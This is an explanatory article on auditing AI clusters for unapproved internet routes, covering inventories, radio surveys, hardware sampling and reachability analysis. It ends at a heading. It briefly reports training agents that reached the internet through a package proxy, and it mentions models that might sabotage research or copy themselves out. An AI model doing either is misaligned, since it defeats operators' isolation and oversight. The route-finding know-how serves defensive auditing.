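# Checking whether an AI cluster can be reached from the internet

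## What an isolated AI cluster is and how outsiders could reach it

An AI cluster is a large group of servers that trains or runs AI models. Each server holds several accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and fast networks join the servers so thousands of accelerators can work on one model. Most clusters have some connection to the internet, because customers send requests to the models and engineers log in from elsewhere. The operator of an isolated cluster intends it to have no route to or from the internet, or only a few approved ones. Operators usually isolate a cluster to protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model.

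A route here is any chain of cables, radio links, devices and permissions through which data can pass between the internet and a machine in the cluster. An exposure is a route that an outsider could use. Operators have published few audits of frontier AI clusters, so public knowledge comes mainly from draft standards, vendors' reference designs and experience with other kinds of network.

### Zones and networks

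*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into four zones, adapting a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for scientific supercomputers. The paper is a draft, SP 800-239, on which NIST took comments from July to September 2026. The computing zone holds the accelerator servers that train and run models. The data storage zone holds training data and finished models. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, which also contains two systems designed to communicate with the outside. An AI gateway receives requests for a model and passes them to the right servers, and a data transfer node moves bulk data between outside and inside storage. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, schedule jobs and collect logs.

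In practice, the boundary (the set of points where the cluster meets other networks) extends beyond the access zone, where a diagram would place almost all of it. Guo and Tomlinson note that the AI gateway may sit in the computing zone, for example when it serves AI agents, and that training one model across several sites means "exposing internal networks to public infrastructure". They leave the building and the control systems for power and cooling to a separate NIST effort. An auditor must include them, since a cooling controller with a cellular modem and a cable into the management network would also be part of the boundary.

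Four networks usually join the zones. The accelerator fabric links accelerators in different servers and carries heavy training traffic. The storage network connects servers to data. The front-end network carries logins, job control and traffic to and from other systems. The management, or out-of-band, network connects administrators to the management controllers, which are small computers on the motherboards that can control a server independently of its operating system.

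How separate these networks are depends on the design. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for clusters of up to 576 servers, has dedicated fabrics for accelerators and storage, but runs front-end and management traffic over the same physical Ethernet switches and uses switch settings to keep the two apart. The front-end part has an uplink to services outside the cluster, such as a software registry and code repositories. The design also announces routes for both parts to the customer's own network, so the customer's routers have routes to the management controllers as well as the login machines. Administrators manage the accelerator fabric over the same out-of-band network. In NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a design for cloud providers, storage shares the front-end network, management has its own network, and a group of machines with firewalls connects the cluster to outside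 networks.

Neither design is for an isolated cluster, and an operator who wants isolation can leave out the uplinks. But an auditor cannot tell from the label "management network" on a drawing whether that network is separated by cabling or by settings.

A cluster might have 1,000 servers, each with 8 accelerators and 11 physical ports, the sockets that take network cables. Of those ports, 8 are for the accelerator fabric, 2 for the storage or front-end network and 1 for the management controller. The cluster would then have 8,000 accelerators and 11,000 server ports, not counting the switches. Real machines tend to have more ports. NVIDIA's feature summary for the DGX B300, a server with 8 accelerators, lists 8 fabric ports and two dual-port cards for storage and management. NVIDIA's product page adds a 1-gigabit port for the server itself and another for its management controller, for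 a total of 14. Both dual-port cards also have their own management controllers, which connect to the out-of-band network. Some ports are left empty and could become part of a route only if someone plugged in a cable. For example, NVIDIA's port list for a related machine, the GB200, marks one 1-gigabit port "Not Connected".

### How traffic reaches a machine

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header with the network addresses of its sender and receiver and, for most traffic, a port number at each end. Port numbers run from 1 to 65,535 and identify services at an address. They are unrelated to physical ports. Encrypted web servers usually listen on port 443, and a common remote-login service usually listens on port 22.

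Routers forward packets using a table that pairs ranges of addresses with the next device on the way. Many tables also have a default entry that sends all other packets toward the internet. An ordinary connection needs forwarding in both directions. If a packet from outside reaches a server whose network has no route back to the sender, the reply never arrives and the connection doesn't open.

A firewall checks each packet against a list of rules and passes or drops it. Basic rules use only the packet's header ("allow connections to this address on port 443"), while more elaborate devices also inspect the content. Most firewalls also track open connections and let replies through without a separate rule. An inbound connection starts outside the cluster and an outbound connection starts inside, but either can carry data both ways once open. A firewall that blocks every inbound connection but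 permits outbound web traffic therefore still lets commands in if a machine inside the cluster requests them.

Most internal networks use private addresses, and routers on the public internet don't forward packets sent to them. In address translation, a device at the network's boundary replaces the private address on each outgoing packet with its own public one. It records the change in a table, which it uses to send replies back to the right machine. If a packet from outside matches nothing in the table, the device doesn't forward it to any machine inside. A scan from the internet therefore can't see the servers behind the device, even though every one of them may still be able to open connections to the internet.

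A usable two-way route, then, needs all of the following:

1. a physical or radio link at every step;
2. forwarding in both directions;
3. a rule that permits the traffic at every filter along the way, or no filter;
4. something at the inner end that answers an inbound connection or starts an outbound one.

RAND (2024), the American research organization, gives an example from ordinary corporate networks in which everything on the list was present. Hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, had no password on their internet-accessible administration consoles for Kubernetes, software that runs jobs across many servers.

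Removing any one item breaks the route, but some breaks last longer than others. Someone needs physical access to replace a missing cable, but an administrator rushing to fix something else could restore a deleted routing entry or firewall rule with a single edit.

Forwarding is also easier to come by than the list suggests. A server with ports on several networks does not have to act as a router to join them, because a program on it can read data from one port and write it to another. Every server in the illustrative cluster touches at least three networks. People with approved access extend the chain further: if an engineer may log in from a laptop, an intruder who controls the laptop may be able to log in too. And a leak does not need the return path at all, since data can leave over a link that carries nothing back. (Defenders use the same fact when they install a data diode, a device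 whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only.)

### Filtered networks and air gaps

A filtered network has a link to the outside, and devices control what crosses it. An air gap is the absence of any network link between two systems, but people use the term loosely. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a mailing-list discussion from the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates that identify websites. The definition under discussion required that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. One participant suggested adding "or wirelessly", since the original wording did not mention radio. NIST's glossary entry for *logical perimeter* uses "air gap" to mean the point where a person reviews a system's output before it goes further, regardless of the cabling. An auditor looking for routes needs the physical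 sense, with radio included. In that sense, the front-end and management parts of NVIDIA's shared Ethernet network are only filtered from each other.

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) contains the strictest published definition of an isolated AI cluster. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and draws on engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. It also plans a roadmap and prototypes of new security measures, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

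The name SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which ranks systems by the attackers they could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. An SL5 system could plausibly stop most of the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet achieve this. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state's best effort.

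Thiergart and colleagues' definition has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, supports the development, training and internal use of models. It has no external network connections and no components that the public can reach. All its equipment is in "Red Zones", physically hardened areas where wireless devices are banned. Any system with network access to the protected information must also be in a Red Zone, so an auditor can look for devices outside these areas that can reach the network. Even one would break the rule. The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, smaller subnetworks for the machines that directly handle the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only tested and cryptographically signed code, and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

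The standard also calls the enclaves air-gapped, but it allows code deployment and requests to the models across their boundary, with a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. Only the SL5 Network has a physical air gap around it, and the enclaves connect to that network through filters.

Some data and connections still cross even that outer gap. The SL5 Network may span several sites. The links between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state adversary. Training data enters through staging areas that are physically separate from the internal systems, and moves on only after screening. RAND's "completely isolated network" also allows external connections that production requires. So even the strictest published designs have approved crossings, and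 an audit has to check that each does only what its approval allows and that no others exist.

### Who would use a route, and for what

Thiergart and colleagues plan for a state-backed operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Attackers need far fewer resources to use a route left open by accident, as the Kubernetes consoles show.

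In security plans, the attacker's purpose is most often to steal model weights. RAND explained why in 2024 by comparing the costs of training and running a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while generating text with a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, but ordinary data center links can move that much data quickly. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit links between its 576-server design and the customer's network. At full speed, those two links would carry one terabyte in 40 seconds, while a single 1-gigabit management port would take about two and a quarter hours.

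A link too slow for stealing model weights can still be worth finding and closing, because sabotage takes far less capacity. A few commands or a batch of corrupted training data may be enough. Guo and Tomlinson count data poisoning among the main threats to AI data centers, along with attacks on power and cooling.

Others may want to use the machines. RAND describes attacks on Ray, a software framework that many AI companies use to run their workloads. The intruders stole computing time to mine cryptocurrency, and could also tamper with models and reach sensitive data. These were ordinary deployments that nobody had claimed were isolated.

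The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, treats AI models themselves as a distinct form of insider threat. It says that models that are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or compromised (subverted by an attacker) may try to sabotage research or send themselves out of the cluster. Most of the standard's defenses against states would also apply to this threat, and version 0.1 has no measures specific to it. The possibility makes outbound connections more important to an auditor, because a program that starts inside the cluster does not need anything there to accept a connection from the internet.

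### What an audit has to prove

An operator who says that a cluster is isolated is claiming that, apart from the approved routes, no chain of links, forwarding and permissions connects any point on the internet to any machine in the cluster. One working unapproved route refutes the claim. A search that finds no such route does not prove the claim, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on how likely the search was to find a route if there was one. A test that reports no route when one exists is a false negative, and each search method produces false negatives in its own ways.

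Auditing a cluster is difficult partly because the audit has to cover every port. If auditors examine 99.9 percent of the server ports in the illustrative cluster, 11 remain, and the weights could leave through any one of them. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI data centers change constantly, so a claim that is true on the day of the inspection can become false when a technician connects a laptop the following week.

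The limited evidence on how often this happens comes from government networks, not AI clusters. Many air-gapped Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test for contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. RAND does not say how many networks that figure covers, so it can't be used as the rate for a single site. It does mean that links have appeared on networks whose owners forbid them and constantly test for them.

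## Finding every machine, network port and radio

An audit starts with an inventory of every machine, physical port and radio in the cluster and in the rooms around it. Every later test takes its targets from that list. Engineers who compute possible routes need the settings of every router and firewall, and testers who try to open connections from inside need to know which machines to try. If the list omits a modem, nobody will check its settings, and every listed device can pass the audit while the modem stays online.

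No single record is complete, so auditors collect several and compare them.

### Comparing the records

An auditor starts with the paper records. Purchase orders and delivery notes give the serial number of each machine the operator bought, and cabling records give the two ends of each cable. For the illustrative cluster, these records should list 1,000 servers and 11,000 server ports, plus the switches. Thiergart and colleagues also ask operators to keep an inventory of suppliers that links each product to its purchase and to the system that uses it. An auditor who finds an altered part can then look up what else came from the same supplier.

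Auditors next check the switches. Every Ethernet port has a hardware address (also called a MAC address), which it attaches to everything it sends. A switch records the addresses that appear at each of its ports and usually deletes an address after a few minutes of silence. Auditors need to collect these tables many times over several days, or they will miss a machine that sends something once a night. Many devices also announce their name and port number on each link, typically every 30 seconds, and auditors can draw a cable map from the announcements. Some accelerator fabrics use InfiniBand, a networking technology common in AI clusters, in which a central program called the subnet manager already keeps a map of the devices and links.

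An intruder can defeat much of this. Software can change a hardware address, so a laptop can copy the address of the server it replaced, and anyone who controls a device can turn off its announcements. The state of the link is harder to hide, because a switch port normally shows whether a working device is at the other end of the cable, even if the device sends no traffic.

Servers supply a third set of records. The operating system lists the devices on the server's internal connections, and the management controller separately records many of the same parts. Both can show a network card with no cable plugged in, which a switch can't detect. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft NIST guide for supercomputers, warns that ordinary inventory tools can slow a large system or return wrong results when they scan it from outside. It suggests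 checking the hardware out-of-band or while the machines are idle.

Even with better timing, altered firmware, the built-in software that runs a component, could leave a part out of the list. Guo and Tomlinson note that the firmware of network cards and management controllers runs below the operating system, can bypass many security controls and remains after the operating system is reinstalled. Even if no firmware has been altered, the list would omit a part that draws power from the motherboard but has no data connection to it.

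Finally, someone goes to the racks, reads the serial numbers, follows each cable to both ends and looks at the empty ports. This is slow, but it can reveal a device that exchanges no data with any of the operator's equipment.

The table gives the usual mismatches. Each has an innocent explanation that is more likely than the alarming one.

| Mismatch | Likely innocent cause | What else it could mean | Next step |
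|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records list a machine that nobody can find | Spare in storage, or a return to the vendor | The machine is running on a network that the audit has not covered | Find the machine or proof of its disposal |
| A switch sees a hardware address that is in no purchase record | Loaned test equipment or a technician's laptop | Unauthorized machine | Follow the cable |
| A switch port has a live link but no hardware address | Idle server | A device that only listens | Look at the other end of the cable |
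| A switch port shows more addresses than expected | Virtual machines, or a management controller that shares the port | A small unlisted switch with other machines behind it | Compare with the server's own list, then look |
| A server lists a network card that nobody ordered | Factory substitution or repair | An added route | Open the server |
| A server does not list a card that the operator ordered | Failed or disabled card | A card that someone has hidden or moved to another machine | Open the server |
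| A cable at the rack is in no record | Temporary repair that became permanent | A link that bypasses the firewall | Follow it to both ends |
| A device at the rack appears in no electronic record | Sensor, or equipment without power | A device with its own connection to the outside | Identify its owner and check it for radios |

The comparison is only useful if the inventory records are independent of the switches. Some operators fill their inventory database automatically from what the switches report. An unauthorized machine that was already there when the database was filled will appear in both, so an auditor who compares them won't find it.

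Repairs can cause many of the mismatches an auditor finds. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If technicians replace five parts a day, a 20-day audit will produce 100 mismatches from repairs alone. The auditor can clear each one by checking it against a repair ticket that gives the serial numbers of the old and new parts. If the auditor cleared them in bulk, an improper swap among the 100 would go unnoticed.

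### Equipment that is easy to leave out

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Operators use it to take networking and storage work off the server's main processor. A server may list the DPU as an ordinary network card, but it can have its own network addresses, run its own programs and pass traffic between ports without the server's operating system detecting it. An inventory should list the DPU as a separate computer, and its management controller, if it has one, as another. With one DPU per server, the illustrative cluster would have 2,000 computers that can run network software, not counting management controllers.

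Console servers let administrators reach switches and routers when the normal network has failed. They connect to each device's serial port, a text connection that doesn't appear in any switch's address table. Some also have a cellular modem so that administrators can get in when the site's internet line is down. The modem bypasses the firewall by design and gives access to the devices that control the rest of the network. The inventory may list the console server as a single Ethernet device and omit the modem.

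Power and cooling systems also contain many small computers. Rack power strips, backup batteries, generators, chillers and coolant pumps often have network ports for monitoring, and a building management server collects their readings. The facilities team usually buys this equipment, so its records may be in a different department. The manufacturer may also have a remote support connection. A single cable between the building management server and the management network would extend that connection to the cluster. An engineer might install one for a good reason, such as slowing down jobs automatically when the cooling fails.

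The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires walls, floors and ceilings to stay secure where power, cooling and fire suppression lines pass through them, but lists isolating such shared systems between separate Red Zones as an open question.

Carriers and vendors install equipment that the operator doesn't own. A carrier's terminal for a fiber line may have its own management connection, and a storage vendor may ask for a line so its machines can report faults. There may be no purchase order for this equipment or these lines, but somebody usually pays a monthly bill. Auditors can check the invoices for data circuits, telephone lines and SIM cards, and count the fibers where cables enter the building, including the unused ones.

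### Searching for radios

Cable records and switch tables don't show radio links, so auditors need to survey for them separately with a spectrum analyzer, which measures signal strength at each frequency. An auditor takes readings outside the building to learn which signals are normal there, then walks along the racks with an antenna and looks for signals that get stronger near a particular machine. This is easier in a machine room than in an office. Guo, Licata and colleagues note that supercomputers don't typically include wireless access, so any transmitter among the racks needs an explanation.

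The survey can only find a radio that transmits while the auditor is nearby. If a hidden modem sends a brief signal once an hour and the auditor spends five minutes at each rack, the chance of catching it is 5 in 60, or about 8 percent. Receivers left in place for several days are much more likely to detect it, although they could still miss a modem that transmits only on a particular date or after a command. Auditors can also restart equipment during the survey, because a cellular modem normally tries to register with a network when it powers up.

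Shielding can make a cellular modem harder to find, because a modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits. In a well-shielded room, it may detect no base station and stay silent, but it could still connect later if someone props the door open. To find it, auditors could set up their own small base station inside the shielding and test the equipment next to it, so that the modem has a signal to respond to.

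Some detectors can find electronics that are powered off. They are useful for searching walls and furniture, but are little help inside a server, where nearly everything is electronic.

Removing a radio is more reliable than waiting to detect its transmissions. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and videoconferencing equipment from Red Zones. It also requires all equipment to use cables and the operator to physically remove or disable any wireless parts. An auditor should record whether the operator removed or disabled them, since someone may be able to turn a disabled radio back on.

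The draft also requires radio shielding around Red Zones, and shielded racks for the Weight Enclave systems that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. A modem that transmits at 0.2 watts inside such a rack would produce about 20 trillionths of a watt outside. The range covers the usual cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth bands but not the highest-frequency 5G bands, which start at about 24 gigahertz, though ordinary walls block much of that signal. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

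### Reports of undeclared radios in solar inverters

The best-known recent reports of undeclared communication hardware come from the power industry, not from AI clusters. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems had found that some Chinese solar inverters contained communication devices not listed in their product documents. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels or batteries to the grid's alternating current. According to one source, the experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Utilities usually put inverters behind firewalls to block direct communication with China, but a hidden radio could bypass them.

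The story relies on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to disclose functions, and that "this functionality may not have malicious intent". The security writer Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). The trade journal pv magazine wrote that it could not verify the information in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025).

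Later official warnings add limited new evidence. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), another Reuters story, describes an August 2025 Federal Highway Administration advisory that cited federal and state reporting of undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. The Department of Transportation described the advisory as a summary of "public and unclassified reporting", so it may partly repeat the May story. The article also mentions a Danish industry group's separate but vague statement that unexplained components had been found in imported energy equipment.

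In *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) cited the Reuters story and said a Department of Energy report corroborated it. That report, Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), came out six months before the story, and the alert quotes none of its findings.

It is plausible that some of this equipment contained undocumented radios, but the public evidence is too thin to estimate how common they are, and none of these accounts describes anyone using one in an attack. A manufacturer might have an ordinary reason for including a radio, such as using the same circuit board in models with and without remote monitoring. An auditor has to deal with the radio either way, because the documents don't mention it and it could form part of a route.

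A radio in a battery unit can expose an AI cluster only if there is a path from the unit to the cluster, such as a monitoring cable. The US highway agency told operators to list their inverters, scan them with spectrum analysis, remove or disable undocumented radios and separate the networks. The FRA recommended treating inverters and battery controllers as networked equipment, "not as passive appliances".

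Data center operators can't rely on equipment rules in place of their own search. In July 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk, then narrowed the listing less than a month later. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that the revised rule covers only inverters that work in parallel with the grid and can feed power back to it. It now includes those with wired connections such as Ethernet, and those merely designed to accept a communication part. It excludes standalone rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current, and inverters that don't interact with the grid. A backup power unit that never feeds the grid would probably be outside the rule, although a radio inside it would matter just as much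 to the cluster.

### Opening and testing the hardware

Opening a machine may reveal a radio that isn't transmitting or a chip that isn't on any list. Thiergart and colleagues ask operators to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical testing. They let the operator decide how often to inspect and how many machines to check.

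Inspectors usually begin by comparing the open machine with photographs of one they trust. An X-ray image can show extra parts underneath a chip or between the layers of a circuit board, although heat sinks and other dense metal may hide them. Material analysis can show whether the solder, casing and other materials match those of the genuine part. Inspectors also measure resistance, power use and other electrical properties, which an added component may change. None of these methods is likely to find a small change within a chip with billions of transistors. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass all other security mechanisms.

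All these comparisons need a reliable reference. If the manufacturer put the same undeclared radio in every unit, the units will match each other and the reference. Inspectors then have to compare the hardware with the design documents and ask what each part is for, which takes far longer than looking for differences.

### How many machines to inspect

If fully inspecting a server takes two hours, inspecting 1,000 servers takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. The labor would double in an SL5 Red Zone, because Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people to be present at all times. Operators will therefore want to inspect only a sample.

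Whether a sample is enough depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Under the SL5 draft, operators would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that security features work, for example that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A design flaw in such a feature would be present in every chip, so a few tests may be enough to find it. For the same reason, Guo, Licata and colleagues say that scanning one of a set of identical machines for software vulnerabilities may be sufficient. But a server that somebody has tampered with is no longer identical to the others, so inspectors can't find the tampering by testing the other servers.

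Suppose one of the cluster's 1,000 servers contains a hidden radio, and inspectors would always find it if they checked that server. If they check 100 servers chosen at random, they have a 10 percent chance of finding the radio. For a 95 percent chance, they must check 950.

The odds improve if there are more altered servers, because the inspectors need to find only one to know that something is wrong. With five, the chance that all five escape a sample of 100 is

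900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59,

which leaves a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Altered servers among 1,000 | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Sampling works well for finding careless or widespread tampering but poorly for finding a single altered machine. An attacker who tampers with servers at the factory may not know where each will end up, and so may have to alter many to get one into the right cluster, but someone with access to the machine room can alter just one.

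Inspectors sometimes miss alterations. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector who opens an altered server notices the change 80 percent of the time. If one of the 1,000 servers is altered, the chance of finding it with 100 inspections falls from 10 to 8 percent. If five are altered, the chance of finding at least one falls from 41 to about 34 percent. Even inspecting all 1,000 servers gives only an 80 percent chance of finding a single altered one, so no sample size can raise that chance to 95 percent.

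A second method can help if it fails for different reasons. If X-ray imaging and electrical testing each catch 80 percent of alterations, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. Inspectors could then reach a 95 percent chance of detection by applying both to 990 of the 1,000 servers. Repeating the X-ray would help much less, because a part that looks like a normal component the first time will probably look like one again.

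False alarms add to the work. If inspectors wrongly flag 1 percent of the servers that have nothing wrong with them, a full inspection produces about ten false alarms, and someone has to investigate each as if it were real.

Inspectors should choose servers from every shipment, since tampering may be limited to one, and keep the selection secret until they arrive, so that nobody can swap a server beforehand. If they inspect periodically, they should not repeat a server until they have checked them all. In a cluster of 1,000, if inspections always detect tampering, checking 100 servers not yet inspected each quarter would find a server altered before the first round within ten rounds, or two and a half years. Drawing 100 at random from all 1,000 each time would take 29 rounds, or more than seven years, to give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

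## Computing possible routes from network configurations

An inventory shows which devices and cables exist. Engineers can find out which of them form a route by collecting the settings of every router, switch and firewall and computing where packets could go. This method, called reachability analysis, sends no packets, so it can't disturb a training job. It also covers every packet that anyone could send, unlike a scan, which is limited to the packets the tester sends.

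Most filtering rules check the sender's and receiver's addresses (32 bits each in IPv4, the most common addressing system), two port numbers (16 bits each) and an 8-bit protocol code. Those 104 bits allow about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. A tester sending a billion packets a second would need roughly 640 trillion years to try them all. Reachability analysis avoids this by handling headers in large groups that the devices treat alike.

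### Headers as sets

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) describes a version of the method that works for any protocol. This version ignores what the fields in a header mean and treats the header as a string of L bits, so every possible header is a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ. A wildcard expression describes a group of headers by giving each bit as 0, 1 or x, where x stands for either value. For example, 1x0 covers the headers 100 and 110. Any set of headers can be written as a union of such expressions.

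Two expressions overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. The overlap keeps every fixed bit from either expression and has an x only where both do. For example, 1xx0 ∩ x01x = 1010.

Each device becomes a transfer function, which takes a header h arriving at physical port p and gives the headers and ports at which the packet can leave:

T(h, p) → {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

A router's function determines the outgoing port from the destination address. A firewall's function returns either the same header or nothing, and an address translator's function changes some of the header's bits. A separate function, Γ, maps a header at the port on one end of a cable to the port on the other end, and returns nothing if the port has no cable.

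To find out whether anything can get from the internet to a server, the program does the following:

1. Start with the set of all headers (every bit an x) at the port that faces the internet.
2. Apply the first device's transfer function, which usually splits the set into several smaller ones, and discard any that are empty.
3. Use Γ to move each remaining set along its cable to the next device.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 along every path, abandoning a path if it returns to a port it has already visited.
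5. Combine the sets that arrive at the server.

In symbols, the reachability from a to b is a union over all the paths between them, where T₁ to Tₙ are the devices on each path:

R(a→b) = ⋃ Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

If R is empty, no packet can get through. Otherwise, because devices may change headers along the way, the program runs the functions backward from the server to find which headers an outsider would have to send. It can also identify the rule that let the packets through. To check outbound traffic, an auditor starts at the server instead and looks for packets that reach the internet.

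The number of expressions could multiply at every device, because R₁ expressions passing through R₂ rules can produce R₁ × R₂ new ones. Kazemian and colleagues argue that in real networks each expression matches only a few rules. If so, the running time grows with dR², where d is the largest number of devices on a path and R is the largest number of rules in a device. Doubling the rules in every device would then make the computation take about four times as long, which is manageable, whereas trying every possible packet would take twice as much work for each bit added to the header.

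### A route around the firewall

Suppose that a small cluster uses headers of only six bits: two for the destination network, two for the machine on that network and two for the service. The office network is 01, the storage network is 10 and the servers' front-end network is 11. Service 01 is file transfer. There are four devices:

- The border router sends file transfers for the office (01xx01) to the office network, so that outside partners can deliver data. It sends anything for the front-end network (11xxxx) to the firewall and drops the rest, including everything for the storage network.
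- The firewall drops everything that arrives from the border router.
- The storage gateway has one port on the office network, where it is machine 10, and one on the storage network. It accepts file transfers from the office side and passes them to any machine on the storage network.
- The storage switch delivers packets to the right machine. The server in question is machine 11.

The analysis begins with all 64 headers, and the border router splits them between two paths.

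| Stage | Path through the firewall | Path through the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sent from the internet | xxxxxx (64 headers) | xxxxxx (64 headers) |
| After the border router | 11xxxx (16) | 01xx01 (4) |
| Accepted by the next device | none | 011001 (1) |
| After the gateway changes the destination | none | 10xx01 (4) |
| At the server's storage port | none | 101101 (1) |

The gateway's row comes from the intersection 01xx01 ∩ 0110xx = 011001. The gateway then replaces the destination with any address on the storage network, which gives 10xx01. The last intersection, 10xx01 ∩ 1011xx = 101101, is not empty, so there is a route.

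Taken alone, the firewall's rules block everything, and the border router correctly drops packets for the storage network. Running the functions backward shows why an outsider can still reach the server. The outsider sends 011001, a file transfer to a machine in the office, and the packet carries the server's address only after the gateway puts it there. If the operator unplugs the gateway's office cable, Γ returns nothing for that port and R becomes empty.

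The example works only if someone has given the gateway a transfer function. A real storage gateway may relay files without forwarding packets, and a program that models only routers and firewalls would treat it as the end of the path. It is safer to assume that anything the gateway accepts on one port can leave by the other with any header. Kazemian and colleagues allow a similar simplification for address translators, using x for bits whose new value is unknown.

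An auditor can't apply that assumption everywhere, though. Every server in the illustrative cluster of 1,000 has ports on at least three networks, so the analysis would report that all of those networks can reach each other. Someone has to decide which machines run software that could relay data, and overlooking one produces a false negative.

AI agents found a relay of this kind at OpenAI in 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) recounts that agents in training had no internet access but could reach a proxy, a server that fetched software packages for them. In late May, the agents reached the internet by making the proxy send requests on their behalf. A network model that treated the proxy as an endpoint would have shown no route to the internet.

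### Results on real networks

Kazemian and colleagues tested their software on Stanford University's backbone, which had 16 routers, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filtering rules. On a laptop, the software took 151 seconds to build the model and an average of 13 seconds to answer a reachability question. For one question, they computed which traffic could pass from the student dorms' router to the computer science department's, and confirmed all the restrictions that administrators had described in comments in the configuration file. They had only those comments to check the result against, because the software doesn't compute which traffic should be allowed.

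The same software can check whether two networks that share switches stay separate, which matters for designs like NVIDIA's, where front-end and management traffic use the same equipment. It first checks that the two networks share no headers on any shared port. Then it applies the transfer functions to check whether a device that rewrites headers could move a packet from one network into the other. With 500 existing networks, each described by 50 wildcard expressions, the first check on a new network took 4.7 seconds.

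Stanford's model used forwarding tables from running routers, so it could find an error only after someone had made it. Batfish, an open-source tool, works from configuration files and can test a change before it goes live. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. Batfish translates each manufacturer's files into a common format. It then simulates the routers exchanging routes with their neighbors until the routes stop changing, which gives the forwarding table each router should have. Finally, it pushes sets of headers through those tables, much as Kazemian and colleagues do, but stores the sets more compactly. If it finds a violation, it shows an example packet and a similar packet that behaves correctly.

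Batfish can also check whether replies can get back. It computes which connections each firewall would record from the outgoing packets, adds rules that let the replies through, and runs the analysis in the other direction. Brown and colleagues say that most tools able to handle large networks don't do this. An auditor needs both results because data can leak even if traffic can flow in only one direction.

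Brown and colleagues tested Batfish on 11 real networks with between 75 and 2,735 devices. The largest was a data center network with almost 16 million routes. Batfish took about 5 minutes on a laptop to read that network's configuration files, compute its forwarding tables and answer 100 questions about which sources could reach a destination.

The original Batfish paper, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, reported many violations in the configurations of two large university networks. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day. In a later case, an engineer planned to change two border devices, but Batfish showed that the change required edits to ten.

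By 2023 Batfish's online user groups had more than 1,700 members, and Oracle used Batfish to analyze virtual networks in its cloud. Many organizations run it periodically on their current configurations, partly to catch changes made outside the normal process. Brown and colleagues say such changes are common in most networks. They also found that engineers often leave old errors alone unless the risk is serious, because a repair can introduce new ones. An operator of an isolated cluster can't leave an unapproved route in place for that reason.

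### Amazon's and Microsoft's checks

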